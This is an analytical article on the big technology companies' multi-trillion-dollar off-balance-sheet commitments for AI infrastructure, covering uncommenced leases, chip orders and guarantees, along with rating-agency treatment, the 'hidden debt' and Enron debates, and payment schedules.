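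Purchase commitments roughly tripled while uncommenced leases rose by about 65 percent, so the commitments went from less than half of the combined total to nearly 60 percent. Alphabet accounts for about 60 percent of the five companies' increase in purchase commitments. Its own rose from $72.5 billion in 2025 to $707 billion by the summer, according to Axios. The purchase commitments Morgan Stanley counted are for chips, memory and networking equipment.

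Leung's and Morgan Stanley's matching spring totals suggest that they measure orders the same way. If so, new orders made up about $375 billion of the $490 billion that Alphabet's summer filing added to Leung's total. Most of the remaining roughly $115 billion was presumably leases.

Some of the summer growth occurred in earlier quarters. Microsoft's spring figure combines leases as of March 2026 with $142.1 billion of purchase commitments that, as Leung points out, date from June 2025. A count that moves to Microsoft's June 2026 accounts therefore adds a full year of new orders at once. The spring total was probably somewhat too low, and the summer increase somewhat too large.

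The autumn total can also be partly reconstructed. July's $1.65 trillion, plus the $490 billion from Alphabet's June accounts and the $390 billion by which Meta's commitments grew between March and September, comes to $2.53 trillion. That sum still uses spring figures for Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle. The Moody's total implies that those three had added at least $200 billion by the summer, because Alphabet and Meta can account for only about $800 billion of the $1 trillion rise to that point. Including this increase brings the total to roughly $2.74 trillion.

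Reaching $3.2 trillion would take about $460 billion more, from Alphabet's third quarter and whatever else Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle signed. If the November total includes guarantees at their summer level, the missing amount falls to about $320 billion. Either amount is plausible, because the five companies had just added about $1 trillion between two counts.

### Adding companies

Expanding the count from five companies to nine explains less than a third of the rise from $1.65 trillion to nearly $3 trillion, although Chen attributes the rise to that wider count. The Wall Street Journal counts $3.1 trillion in leases and purchases for nine companies, and the equivalent Moody's figure for five is about $2.66 trillion. Nvidia, Broadcom, the chipmaker AMD and the rocket company SpaceX therefore contributed at most about $440 billion of the $1.45 trillion difference. Nearly all the rest is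 growth at the original five.

Conversely, a wider count can be mistaken for pure growth. 董 writes that the total rose by about 50 percent in two months, from roughly $1.8 trillion to $3 trillion. That would be a rise of two-thirds, and the starting figure is probably Morgan Stanley's May count, which covered only six of the nine companies. The two months also seem to be the time between press reports, while the accounts behind them are about three months apart.

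Counts that cover the same companies produce similar totals. Morgan Stanley and Moody's came within about $100 billion of each other for the five companies, and Morgan Stanley and the Federal Reserve both counted about $3 trillion for the seven that include Nvidia and Broadcom.

### Guarantees, dates and other contracts

Guarantees have a fairly small effect on the total, despite their role in deals such as Meta's Louisiana venture. Moody's counted $137 billion of them at the five companies, about 5 percent of its total. 董 cites a Bloomberg report that puts residual value guarantees in AI financing at only about $70 billion, with Nvidia and Broadcom among the guarantors. Moody's probably used a broader category. Whether to count guarantees matters more for Meta, whose Louisiana and El Paso guarantees start at a combined $41 billion, and for Broadcom, which guaranteed a single $35 billion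 debt deal.

The cut-off date can matter almost as much. Meta had $279 billion of uncommenced leases at the end of June, but the Wall Street Journal's figure was $347 billion. The $68 billion difference is exactly the value of the leases that Meta signed in July and disclosed in the same report. Both figures are correct, but the Journal's includes what was known when the report came out. Adding the July leases to Moody's figure of about $1.09 trillion would also bring it close to the Journal's $1.2 trillion.

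Purchase commitments can also include contracts that have nothing to do with AI. Leung's list covers energy, inventory, content and other goods and services as well as infrastructure and computing capacity, so it could include both Amazon's film rights and Alphabet's chip orders. But commitments have grown so fast that the non-AI share is probably limited. If none of the $528 billion of commitments at the end of 2025 related to AI, which is very unlikely, and everything added since then did, the non-AI part would still be less than a fifth of the $2.8 trillion.

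Companies also describe similar contracts differently. According to Leung, some disclosed amounts include open purchase orders, while others are minimum quantities or cancellation fees. If Harrow, the invented computing company, could cancel its $4 billion server order for a 10 percent fee, it might report either $4 billion or $0.4 billion in its notes. An outsider working only from the published notes can't fully correct for these differences.

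Discounting future lease payments would change the totals more than leaving out the guarantees would. If all the uncommenced leases in the Moody's count resembled Harrow's 15-year lease at signing, discounting them at 5 percent would reduce their total from $1.09 trillion to about $0.69 trillion.

### Double counting

Suppose Harrow orders its $4 billion of servers from a chip company, which then orders $1.5 billion of parts to build them. Counting both orders gives $5.5 billion, which is a fair measure of what companies have promised to pay. But it overstates how much revenue the industry needs, because the chip company will pay for its parts out of the money from Harrow. AI services only have to earn enough to cover the $4 billion.

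Nvidia is in the chip company's position. It orders chips from manufacturers such as TSMC in Taiwan and sells the finished products to the cloud companies, and the totals include both its orders and theirs. 虎嗅网 reports that Nvidia's inventory and purchase commitments had reached 32 percent of its expected revenue for the 2027 financial year, compared with the usual 20 percent or so. Nvidia has ordered ahead because it expects its customers to keep buying. If they stopped, its commitments and theirs would become a problem at the same time.

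Including Nvidia and Broadcom with the other five companies raises Morgan Stanley's total by about $300 billion, or a tenth of the $3 trillion, which is a rough ceiling on this overlap. The true overlap is smaller because both also supply customers outside the group. A total for only the five cloud and advertising companies avoids this problem but can still double count. If one of the other four supplies some of the cloud computing that Meta has agreed to buy, the total will include both Meta's commitment and the supplier's leases and chip orders for the same computing.

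Totals that also include the debts of developers and financing vehicles would double-count much more. Morgan Stanley's analysts noted that suppliers and developers can borrow against large technology companies' leases, guarantees and orders, according to Axios. Meta's rent in Louisiana, for example, will help repay the bonds that paid for the campus, so adding the $12.3 billion of rent to the $27 billion of debt would count some of the same money twice.

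Broadcom's $35 billion deal, known as Big Sky, is more complicated. Investors including Apollo and Blackstone finance custom AI chips that the AI company Anthropic leases, and Broadcom guarantees part of the arrangement, according to 董. One set of chips can therefore lead to a loan, Anthropic's lease payments, Broadcom's guarantee and Broadcom's orders for parts. Only Broadcom's guarantee and orders belong in a count of the seven companies, but a broader survey of AI debt could easily include all four.

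IT之家's summary of Nikkei's article mentions circular investment, in which suppliers fund their own customers. This can inflate sales and backlog, but money that Nvidia has already invested doesn't add directly to a total of commitments, because it is not a future payment.

### The $3.2 trillion and $4.1 trillion figures

The November total would be consistent with the other counts if it covered the five companies using accounts to the end of September, as the partial rebuild suggests. It could also cover a wider group using accounts to the end of June, since the seven-company and nine-company counts had already reached about $3 trillion by then.

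The claim that the total nearly doubled in six months is much more accurate on the first reading. Even if the November figure includes $137 billion of guarantees and Nikkei's includes none, the increase without them is still about 86 percent. On the second reading, part of the increase comes from adding companies, and the original five's total grew by closer to 60 percent. The first reading seems more likely because it matches the stated six months and Meta's own growth over that period.

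The $4.1 trillion total is harder to explain. If the November figure covers the five companies and excludes guarantees, adding the other four companies in the Wall Street Journal's count would bring it to about $3.6 trillion, and perhaps $200 billion of guarantees would raise it to $3.8 trillion. That still leaves $300 billion unexplained. The companies were only starting to publish their September accounts in late October, so a count made then probably had to use older figures.

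The $4.1 trillion total is easier to reproduce if it includes debt already on the balance sheets. Morgan Stanley's August analysis put recorded debt and leases at $770 billion for seven companies, and the Wall Street Journal's figures imply about $1 trillion for nine. Adding either to $3.2 trillion gives between $4.0 trillion and $4.2 trillion. This explanation is a guess from arithmetic, but if it is right, the $4.1 trillion measures total obligations and does not conflict with the November figure. Without a source, the $4.1 trillion figure is not evidence that off-balance-sheet commitments had passed $4 trillion.

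### The comparison with $1.35 trillion of recorded debt

Leung found that the five companies' balance sheets add up to the $1.35 trillion that Nikkei called debt only if you count every liability. That total includes unpaid bills, wages and taxes, lease liabilities on buildings already in use, and deferred revenue, which is money customers have paid for services they have yet to receive. Bonds, loans and other borrowings made up only $430 billion of it.

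Figures for individual companies support him. The Wire, an Indian news site, reports that Nikkei's comparison puts Meta's recorded debt at about $140 billion. Meta's long-term debt was about $59 billion, so most of the $140 billion must be something other than long-term debt. Alphabet had even less long-term debt, $46.5 billion at the end of 2025, according to *Google, Meta and the AI ‘hyperscalers’ are on a $1 trillion borrowing* (Gerut, 2026).

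Notebookcheck, a technology site, also reported the same $1.35 trillion as the interest-bearing debt of the world's 1,300 largest technology companies, citing Nikkei Asia and data from QUICK FactSet. The match seems to be a coincidence. That figure measures a different kind of obligation at a far larger group of companies, so it doesn't confirm Nikkei's comparison, though someone searching for the number could think it does.

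The choice of recorded amount makes a large difference to the ratio:

| Recorded amount | Companies | Amount | Commitments as a multiple |
|---|---|---|---|
| All liabilities, in Nikkei's comparison | 5 | $1.35tn | 1.2 |
| Borrowings, from Leung | 5 | $0.43tn | 3.8 |
| Debt and leases, from Morgan Stanley | 7 | $0.77tn | 3.9 |
| Leases and long-term borrowings, from the Wall Street Journal | 9 | About $1tn | 3 |

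Leung treats the mislabelled $1.35 trillion as a central flaw in the case for alarm. Yet correcting it raises the commitments from slightly more than the companies' recorded debts to nearly four times as much. His better point is that the comparison sets a sum of future payments, which may stretch over 30 years, against what the companies owe today. The full headline of Ma's *After a nearly 1,000% surge, the AI debt orgy can’t last forever* (2026) obscured this difference by calling the $1.65 trillion "hidden borrowing", though the companies have not borrowed any of it.

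Comparing leases only with other leases avoids most of these problems. According to the Moody's figures in Fortune, the five companies had $969 billion of undiscounted lease commitments at the end of 2025. Of that, $662 billion was for leases that had not begun, on buildings and equipment the companies could not yet use. That is more than twice the $307 billion they still owed on leases already under way.

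## Whether the commitments should be called hidden debt

TechSpot's *Amazon, Meta, Microsoft, and other US tech giants are hiding $1.65 trillion* (2026) put the five companies' total debt at roughly $3 trillion. That figure seems to be the sum of Nikkei's totals for off-balance-sheet commitments ($1.65 trillion) and recorded liabilities ($1.35 trillion). Only about $430 billion of that was borrowed, so a reader who takes "debt" to mean borrowing would think the companies had borrowed about seven times as much as they had.

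Many people who use the word know this, but mean that the commitments burden a company as a loan would. Others answer that companies routinely sign contracts for future goods, and that these are disclosed in public filings. Credit analysts, who judge whether borrowers can repay, focus less on the name than on how much of each commitment to add to a company's debt.

### The case that they are debt in substance

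Harrow, the invented computing company, owes its landlord $1 billion a year under a data center lease with no exit clause. If it had borrowed money to build the data center instead, it would owe its lenders a fixed sum every year. Missing a payment would be a default in either case, and a bank considering a loan to Harrow has to ask whether Harrow can afford the payments, whether they go to a landlord or to lenders.

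This reasoning is already part of US accounting rules for leases that have begun. A lease on an unfinished building differs mainly in that the tenant can't use the building yet. People who call the rent hidden debt think a two-year wait for construction makes little difference to what Harrow has promised.

The wait makes a large difference to what the accounts show. In *Hyperscalers' reported AI-related lease commitments may understate economic risk* (2026), Moody's reported that the five companies' undiscounted payments on leases already under way rose from $234 billion at the end of 2024 to $307 billion at the end of 2025. Payments on uncommenced leases rose from $231 billion to $662 billion. The leases under way therefore accounted for only about a seventh of the total increase.

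Wan Zhe, a professor at Beijing Normal University, told 倪 that such obligations do not vanish and have a clear path onto the balance sheet. Wan thinks they do no harm if AI earns money on schedule, but could temporarily wipe out profits if payments fall due while data centers are losing value. 倪 also cited an executive at a Japanese audit firm, who described growing concern that the companies' real financial burden far exceeds what their balance sheets show.

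This argument is much stronger for leases than for orders, because nearly every uncommenced lease will become a liability that lasts for years, while an order becomes a liability only briefly, if at all. By the summer of 2026, orders made up most of the five companies' commitments.

### Shadow borrowing

Economists at the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which central banks own, made a more precise version of the argument about a narrower group of deals. *Financing the AI infrastructure boom* (Eren, Krohn and Todorov, 2026) describes deals like Meta's in Louisiana, in which a separate vehicle borrows privately to build a data center and repays its lenders from the technology company's rent. It calls this "shadow borrowing", defined as obligations "economically akin to debt" that largely sit outside corporate balance sheets. The views are the economists' own and not necessarily those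 of the BIS.

The term "hidden debt" fits these deals because someone has borrowed money. Lenders advanced $27 billion to the Louisiana vehicle because of what Meta had promised. But no lender has advanced money against an ordinary order for chips that a supplier has yet to make, so the term does not fit all of Nikkei's $1.65 trillion or the November report's $3.2 trillion.

The known deals of this type total only about $98 billion. City AM lists $27 billion for Meta, $38 billion for Oracle and $20 billion for xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, and Meta's El Paso venture adds $12.5 billion. The list is certainly incomplete. Independent developers also borrow against leases with technology companies, which has much the same effect even if the tenant owns no part of the building. But a total several times larger would still be a modest part of the $3.2 trillion.

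City AM also reports that Meta is paying roughly $6.5 billion in extra financing costs, nearly a quarter of the amount borrowed, to keep the $27 billion off its balance sheet. This is strong evidence that Meta cares about where the debt appears, since it could have borrowed more cheaply in its own name. But some of the $6.5 billion pays for the right to leave after four years, which a bond would not have given Meta. Outsiders have no obvious way to tell how much.

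### What Moody's criticized in February 2026

Moody's criticism of US accounting rules also centers on the right to leave. Under those rules, rent for optional renewal years counts only if renewal is "reasonably certain", which Moody's reads as a chance of more than 70 percent. A tenant that renews will often have to pay for a new generation of chips as well, so a company can justifiably say that it does not know so far ahead whether it will renew.

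US rules also treat a residual value guarantee in a lease more leniently than other guarantees. Suppose Harrow guarantees another company's $5 billion loan and has a 10 percent chance of having to pay all of it. Harrow has to record the guarantee's fair value at the start, roughly $0.5 billion. If Harrow instead gives its own landlord a residual value guarantee with the same expected cost as part of a lease, it records nothing until a payment becomes probable.

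Harrow also wouldn't have to update its estimate of the guarantee's cost in the notes, even if the building lost a third of its value. Moody's wants companies to report material changes in the expected payment even when they think they will probably renew.

The best support for the word "hidden" is that investors have no regular figure for what the guarantees will probably cost, though companies do publish their future rent and the size of their orders. The gap is narrow because guarantees are a small part of the published totals, but it matters much more for Meta.

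Press accounts made the criticism sound harsher than it was. 倪, citing the *Financial Times*, reported that the rules let technology companies hide tens of billions of dollars of potential liabilities. In its report, Moody's criticizes the rules for giving investors too little information. It does not accuse the companies of hiding anything, and it repeatedly calls their use of the rules reasonable. David Gonzales, who co-wrote the report, told IFR that the accounting for Meta's Louisiana deal was "not in line with the expected economics of this transaction" (*Moody's opinion threatens to derail off-balance-sheet data centre deals*, 2026).

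### The case that they are ordinary contracts

Leung objects to the word "debt" mainly because a borrower has already received money and has to give it back. With an uncommenced lease or an order, the lessor or supplier still has to deliver. Harrow has not spent anyone else's money by signing its lease. Airlines order aircraft years in advance, and people don't usually say an airline has borrowed the price of a plane it hasn't received.

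Leung suggests an accurate name, "disclosed but unrecognized future commitments". "Unrecognized" is the accounting term for an item that is not on the balance sheet.

A commitment differs from a debt mainly in timing. A family with a mortgage has already received the money it borrowed, so it has to repay the loan even if the house burns down. Harrow hasn't received its servers yet, and it is free of the order if the supplier fails to deliver. People who say the commitments aren't debt often add that the companies get something useful for their payments, but a family with a mortgage also gets a house.

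But most critics worry that demand for AI computing will fall short, not that suppliers will fail. If demand did fall short, the suppliers would be eager to deliver, and Harrow would have to pay for servers and a building it no longer needed. A firm commitment would then hurt Harrow in much the same way as a loan.

In the fact-check, Leung accepts that some of the commitments are economically similar to debt and rejects only the claim that all $1.65 trillion is. Leung also finds that the total does not include plans the companies could simply drop, because every item in the reconstruction is contractual, although some contracts are firmer than others. Leung and Yamada therefore agree on the amount and on its basis in real contracts, but they disagree about what to call it and what to compare it with.

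They disagree even less about the word "hidden", since both accept that the amounts are in public filings and Yamada's concern is that individual investors might miss them. The Wire took a middle position, saying that the companies disclose the obligations but not where most investors or headline writers look.

None of the three offers evidence about what investors know. Anyone can find Meta's total by adding two numbers from its notes, but a total for five companies takes more work. Professional investors have had Moody's lease count since February and Morgan Stanley's wider count since May, so the amounts are unlikely to have surprised most of them by November.

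According to Lichtenberg, Federal Reserve governor Michael Barr warned about a different kind of opacity, which can worsen market selloffs because "it is hard to know where risk resides". Even with a complete list of Meta's commitments, investors would still need to know which funds, insurers and banks had lent money based on them.

### The defense that the companies can afford it

Matt Britzman of Hargreaves Lansdown told City AM that Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft were expected to spend over $600 billion on capex in 2026, "so it's not like these companies are trying to hide their ambitions". Their combined cash from operations would approach $700 billion. The companies point to future revenue. John Williams, president of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, said that the companies behind the extra borrowing had high earnings and that he was "not as worried" about leverage for now,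 according to The Star's *Furious pace of AI investment on some Fed officials' radar now* (2026).

These are good reasons to think that a crisis is not close, but they don't show whether the commitments are debt, because a company can have debts that it can easily repay.

Britzman's remark that off-balance-sheet arrangements look "modest in scale" is reasonable for the three financing deals in the City AM article, which total $85 billion. It would not fit all the leases and orders together, which Morgan Stanley put at about three years of the five companies' cash from operations. The capex forecast is public, but it leaves out rent.

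The Federal Reserve's November report gives some support to both sides. According to 第一财经's *美联储发布重磅报告* (2026), the report said that strong cash flows had reduced the large cloud companies' need to borrow, at least until this year. It also said that exposure to a downturn may be far higher than the liabilities on the balance sheet for chipmakers that guarantee the resale value of their chips and for cloud companies that invest in smaller firms and support their borrowing.

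### How rating agencies count the commitments

A rating agency can make its own adjustment for an obligation, whatever the obligation is called. Moody's calculates an "adjusted debt" for each company, which is its borrowings plus other items that Moody's considers similar. The February report treats each type of commitment differently.

| Commitment | On the US balance sheet | In Moody's adjusted debt |
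|---|---|---|
| Lease under way | Yes, at present value | Yes |
| Uncommenced lease | No | Only once the lease begins |
| Optional renewal years | Only if renewal is reasonably certain | Possibly, if Moody's expects renewal |
| Guarantee outside a lease | Yes, at fair value at the start | Yes, if the liability is material |
| Residual value guarantee in a lease | Only if payment is probable | Possibly, if Moody's expects a payment |
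| Order for chips or servers | Only between delivery and payment | No adjustment given |

Moody's therefore adds the rent to debt only when a lease begins, just as accountants do. Until then, it uses the uncommenced leases to gauge how much debt is coming. These leases totaled $662 billion at the end of 2025, or 113 percent of the five companies' adjusted debt, implying that this debt was about $586 billion. Moody's notes that the leases will add less than $662 billion to debt because that figure is undiscounted. If they all resembled Harrow's 15-year lease, they would add about $458 billion as they began, or 78 percent of adjusted debt. Moody's expects higher earnings to offset some of this but considers the growth of the AI market very uncertain.

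Orders are easier to account for in a cash flow forecast than as debt. Harrow's server order already lowers its forecast free cash flow for 2028 by $4 billion. An analyst who also added $4 billion to Harrow's debt would count the same payment twice. If Harrow borrows to pay for the servers, the loan will appear in its debt then.

Leases with short first terms are harder. Suppose Harrow's lease ran for only four years, with options to extend it to 15, and Harrow guaranteed part of the building's value. When the lease begins, Harrow also has $15 billion of bonds. At an interest rate of 5 percent, an analyst could reach any of these totals:

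| What the analyst expects | Amount for the data center | Harrow's adjusted debt |
|---|---|---|
| Harrow leaves after four years and owes nothing more | $3.5bn | $18.5bn |
| Harrow leaves after four years and pays $3 billion under the guarantee | $6.0bn | $21.0bn |
| Harrow stays for 15 years | $10.4bn | $25.4bn |

The contract is the same in every row. For Meta's Louisiana campus, the liability in 2029 would be about $38 billion if it included 20 years of rent, compared with $10.9 billion if it included four.

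### Moody's and S&P on the Louisiana guarantee

S&P, Moody's main rival, took a more favorable view of the Louisiana deal in October 2025. According to IFR, S&P said the importance of such a site to Meta's business would normally be a reason to count the vehicle's debt as Meta's own. S&P decided not to because the deal gave Meta enough freedom to leave. It also added nothing to Meta's debt for the guarantee, because an independent appraisal valued the campus well above the guaranteed amount.

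Moody's argues that the accounting liability is unlikely to match either of two plausible outcomes, in which Meta stays and pays many more years of rent, or leaves and makes a large payment under the guarantee. But Meta could also leave while the campus is still worth more than the guaranteed amount. It would then owe nothing beyond the first four years' rent, and the liability in its accounts would have been right. S&P's treatment of the guarantee relies on this outcome, so the agencies' disagreement is mostly about what the campus would be worth if Meta left.

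S&P's view seems too optimistic on this point. Meta is most likely to leave if there is too much AI computing capacity on the market, which is also when another tenant would pay least for the campus. An appraisal made during a shortage is therefore weak evidence of what the campus would be worth if Meta left. S&P did say it would keep monitoring the guarantee and might add it to debt later.

The vehicle that borrowed the money hired S&P to analyze the deal. Companies that issue debt usually pay the agencies that rate it, and most of those that Moody's rates pay Moody's, so the same apparent conflict of interest applies to both agencies. Moody's has not settled on its own figure. Gonzales told IFR that Moody's would consider adjustments case by case.

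The adjustment matters far more for some companies than for others. IFR thought the Moody's report was unlikely to immediately threaten the ratings of Alphabet, Amazon, Meta or Microsoft, because they had little debt for their size. Oracle's rating, by contrast, was only two notches above "junk", the grades for riskier borrowers. In the spring of 2026 Oracle had $261 billion of leases that had not yet started, which would add about $180 billion to its adjusted debt if they resembled Harrow's 15-year lease.

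*AI Credit*, from the smaller rating agency KBRA, likewise treats the growth in off-balance-sheet commitments as an increasingly important part of a company's credit risk, beyond its existing borrowing. So a careful lender will consider these commitments even if the balance sheet shows no liability. It's less clear whether the label matters to the companies. Bankers told IFR that the Moody's opinion might make deals like Louisiana less attractive, yet Meta announced the El Paso venture five months later with nearly the same structure.

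### The Enron comparison

Nikkei's total consists of the companies' own leases and purchase contracts, and it leaves out the debts of vehicles such as Meta's Louisiana venture. Stanciuc was therefore mostly wrong to write that the money in the total is tied up in off-balance-sheet vehicles of the kind Enron used. The comparison with Enron applies to the joint ventures, if it applies to anything.

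Enron used many separate entities to keep debt off its balance sheet and report profits it had not made. Its finance chief, Andrew Fastow, ran some of them and made tens of millions of dollars from their dealings with Enron. Some entities were supposed to protect Enron against losses on its investments, but they depended on Enron's own shares to pay. Enron also recorded what were in effect bank loans as commodity trades. A court-appointed bankruptcy examiner concluded that Enron's debt at the end of 2000 was about $22 billion, while its balance sheet showed about $10 billion.

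Meta's accounts show the rent, the guarantee threshold and the maximum loss for the Louisiana venture, whereas a reader of Enron's accounts could not have worked out the larger number. Meta's partners are outside investment firms, unlike the Enron partnerships run by that company's own finance chief. Meta's auditor also told readers that the decision not to consolidate the venture had been "especially challenging" to assess. US auditors did not have to give this type of warning in Enron's time.

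Gil Luria, an analyst quoted by Stanciuc, said that Enron's crime was hiding its special purpose vehicles rather than having them. That is broadly right, although Enron's notes did mention partnerships run by a senior officer, in language too vague for readers to understand the deals. So a mention in the notes is a poor defense by itself. The notes have to let a reader work out what the company could owe, and Meta's mostly do, except for the likely cost of its guarantees.

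The remaining similarity to Enron is that Meta's guarantees would cost it most in an AI slump. Enron had promised to cover shortfalls at some of its entities if its credit rating and share price fell far enough, so its promises would also cost most when it could least afford them. Meta is in much less danger because it has a large advertising business, but the same kind of promise could get a company with weaker finances into serious trouble.

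Russ Mould of the investment platform AJ Bell made a more defensible comparison in City AM. He cited the author Richard Bookstaber's argument that leverage, complexity and opacity help fuel bubbles, and said these structures would "bring back bad memories for experienced investors". Complex financing can make a downturn worse even if every company has followed the rules.

### Three questions of fact

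Much of the disagreement would disappear if people could answer these questions about the contracts and the companies:

- **How firm are the contracts?** If Harrow can cancel its server order for a small fee, only the fee resembles debt. If it can't cancel, the whole order does once the supplier is ready to deliver.
- **Can the companies pay?** Britzman and Williams rely on today's cash flows, but most of the payments fall due later and many depend on AI revenue that the companies have yet to earn.
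- **Who loses if they can't, or if they decide to leave?** If Meta could leave Louisiana after four years and its landlord's lenders took the loss, four years of rent would be a fair measure of what Meta owes. If the guarantee returned most of that loss to Meta, "shadow borrowing" would be the better description.

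## How firm the contracts are and when the money is due

*Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that at the end of October Bloomberg counted $1.3 trillion of future leases and $1.9 trillion of other orders at Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle. Together these make $3.2 trillion, so the November report probably used this count or one very like it.

The companies will probably pay for most of their orders within five years, but they will pay most of the rent on their leases after that.

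### Orders

*Purchase Commitments, Explained* (Sean, 2026), an article on the investment site Second Order, sets out what Alphabet, Meta and Amazon disclosed for the end of September 2026. Alphabet states how much it must pay within 12 months. Meta and Amazon report by calendar year, so their one-year figures below add the amount for the last quarter of 2026 to three-quarters of the amount for 2027.

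| | Alphabet | Meta | Amazon |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the figure covers | All material purchase commitments | Non-cancelable contracts | Property and equipment only |
| Total | $924bn | $455bn | $160bn |
| Due within a year | $213bn | About $137bn | About $62bn |
| Due later | $711bn | About $318bn | About $98bn |
| Share due within a year | 23% | 30% | 39% |

Together, the three companies owe about 27 percent of these sums within a year. They give less detail about later years. Amazon owes $25 billion to $29 billion a year for property and equipment from 2028 to 2030, and only $2 billion after that. Alphabet expects to make the large majority of its payments for chips and other components by the end of 2031, though some of its energy contracts last until 2054. Sean's account gives no yearly breakdown of the $287 billion Meta owes after 2027.

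These schedules cover about $1.54 trillion of the $1.9 trillion. Another $95 billion is Amazon's commitments for energy, digital content and software, and the rest is Microsoft's and Oracle's commitments. Microsoft's September report gives no total for purchase commitments, so Bloomberg presumably used an older figure.

The companies also measure their orders differently. When a price or quantity can vary, Meta and Amazon count only the minimum they must pay. Alphabet's *Form 10-Q* (2026) for June did the same, but its September note uses the contractual maximum, according to Sean. If so, some of the $113 billion rise in Alphabet's total since June comes from the new method, and Alphabet may be free to buy less than the total.

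### Leases

Rent generally starts when the landlord hands over the building. *Leases Not Yet Commenced* (Sean, 2026) gives the expected start dates. Oracle's leases begin soonest, and all of them start by the end of its 2029 financial year in May 2029. Microsoft's start dates run into its 2034 financial year, and Meta's run to 2036. Tenants sometimes pay a little earlier. Alphabet, for example, made $835 million of advance payments in the first half of 2026 on leases that had not begun.

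Lease lengths vary even more than start dates. Among leases that have not yet begun, Alphabet's run from one to 26 years, Microsoft's from one to 20 and Meta's up to 30. None of these companies gives an average, so the yearly rent is hard to estimate. Once they have all begun, leases totaling $1.3 trillion would cost about $130 billion a year if the average length is ten years, $87 billion if it is 15 and $65 billion if it is 20.

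### The yearly burden

Dividing $3.2 trillion by an average contract length would give a misleading figure, because the orders fall due early and the rent late. A better estimate treats them separately, using these assumptions:

- The orders without a published schedule follow the same pattern as the others, with 27 percent due in the first year.
- A tenth of all orders fall due after five years. This is a guess, based on the long energy contracts and the small amounts Amazon reports after 2030.
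- The leases start at an even pace over the five years from October 2026, and each runs for 15 years at a level rent.

| | Within one year | Years two to five | Later | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orders | $510bn | $1,200bn | $190bn | $1,900bn |
| Leases | $10bn | $210bn | $1,080bn | $1,300bn |
| Total | $520bn | $1,410bn | $1,270bn | $3,200bn |
| Average per year | $520bn | About $350bn | Mostly rent, at up to $87bn | |

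Only about a sixth of the $3.2 trillion falls due in the first year. That is still large compared with the $769 billion of capex the market expected from the five companies in 2026, or the $1 trillion that might follow in 2027. On these figures, the companies have already contracted for up to half of their 2027 capex. The true share is lower because some of the orders are for electricity, films, cloud computing and other things that do not count as capex.

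So most of the orders are future capex under another name, but spread over about five years. The leases are mostly an addition to capex. (Microsoft is a partial exception, since its headline capex figure includes finance leases when they begin.)

The amount due within a year, relative to annual spending, varies a lot between companies. Alphabet's $213 billion slightly exceeds a full year of capex at its third-quarter rate of $51.4 billion. Amazon's $62 billion is little more than a quarter of the $220 billion it expects to spend in 2026, according to *Amazon offers cautious view after disappointing 3Q results* (D'Innocenzio, 2026). The two differ partly because Amazon leaves out routine orders it can generally cancel, while Alphabet's total includes roughly $122 billion of mainly open purchase orders.

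Alphabet has also committed itself further ahead. If nine-tenths of its remaining $711 billion falls due between October 2027 and the end of 2031, it will pay about $150 billion a year, or nearly three-quarters of its current capex. Some of that is for energy and content, and the figure may be too high because it counts maximum quantities. Alphabet would probably still have to renegotiate contracts to halve its spending in 2029. Amazon has much more room to cut, because its published equipment commitments for that year are only $25 billion.

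### Ways out of a contract

Leung notes that some contractually committed payments still depend on delivery or on a project reaching a milestone. A company's options depend on the kind of contract and whether the supplier has delivered.

| Contract | Possible ways out | What the filings leave unclear |
|---|---|---|
| Uncommenced lease | Leave if the developer fails to meet the contract's conditions, or pay to be released | How much is still conditional, and the cost of release |
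| Lease under way | Sublet, pay to be released, or decline to renew | Which leases allow an early exit, and on what terms |
| Long-term chip supply agreement | Buy only the minimum, agree later delivery, or resell the equipment | Penalties, and the minimum at Alphabet |
| Open purchase order | Cancel, sometimes for a fee | The fee |
| Energy contract | Pay a termination fee, or resell the power | The size of the fee |

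The leases seem to be among the firmest contracts. Alphabet describes its uncommenced leases as non-cancelable. Microsoft had $329.1 billion of uncommenced leases in June, and some still depended on conditions in the contracts, according to btw.media. Microsoft did not disclose how much of the total was conditional. A year earlier, Microsoft (2025) reported that some of its leases already under way included options to terminate within a year and others could be extended by up to five years.

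Alphabet's energy contracts usually require it to pay for a minimum quantity of power and include what it calls "substantive termination fees". Its chip agreements may be more flexible about timing. Alphabet warned in June that the amounts it owes may change depending on when its suppliers expect to fill its orders. A delay reduces the payments due this year but doesn't change the total.

Subletting can recover much of the cost of an unwanted lease if someone else wants the building. Suppose Harrow, the invented computing company, no longer needs its data center after five years of a 15-year lease. It still owes $1 billion a year for ten years, or $7.7 billion in present value at a 5 percent discount rate. If Harrow immediately sublets the building for 70 percent of its own rent, it loses $0.3 billion a year, or $2.3 billion in present value. If it finds no tenant, it loses the full $7.7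 billion. The landlord might release Harrow from the lease for a single payment, but has little reason to accept less than it expects to lose by reletting the building.

A tenant usually pays nothing for declining to renew a lease, but declining may be expensive for Meta in Louisiana because it gave a guarantee on the value of the campus.

Alphabet could also end up with more space than it ordered, because it guarantees $48.0 billion of other companies' data center rent (Sean, 2026, *Alphabet's data center backstops nearly triple to $48B*). If one of those tenants defaults, Alphabet can take over the lease for its own use, sublet the space or, under some conditions, pay to end the guarantee. Tenants are most likely to default when demand for computing is weak, and Alphabet might then have too much space already. In its June filing, Alphabet warns of "excess capacity that we cannot easily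 redeploy".

### Companies that have pulled back

In the best-known recent case, Microsoft gave up some data center leases in early 2025. That February, analysts at the investment bank TD Cowen reported that Microsoft had cancelled leases for a couple of hundred megawatts of capacity with at least two operators, in some cases citing delays in buildings or power supply. It had also let preliminary agreements for other sites lapse. In March, TD Cowen estimated that Microsoft had abandoned about two gigawatts of capacity in the United States and Europe, including projects for which it had not signed a lease. Microsoft said it might adjust how fast it built in some areas but would keep growing.

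This case shows that a tenant can sometimes use a developer's delays to escape a signed lease. The cost of doing so is unclear, because Microsoft did not disclose what it paid, if anything. TD Cowen also reported that Google and Meta had taken over some of the capacity, so those landlords had other customers. Microsoft's retreat didn't last, as its uncommenced leases rose from $197 billion in March 2026 to $329.1 billion in June.

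In December 2025, Bloomberg reported that Oracle had delayed the completion of some data centers for OpenAI from 2027 to 2028 because of shortages of labor and materials. Oracle denied that any site it needed for its contract was late. When a landlord delivers a building late, the tenant usually starts paying rent later too, but it may have chips it can't install yet and customers who need them.

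In 2022, Meta cancelled several data center projects while changing to a new design, and recorded a charge of about $1.3 billion for data center assets. The projects were mostly Meta's own, so the charge reflects money already spent on construction more than penalties owed to a landlord. It was also small compared with Meta's capex of over $30 billion that year.

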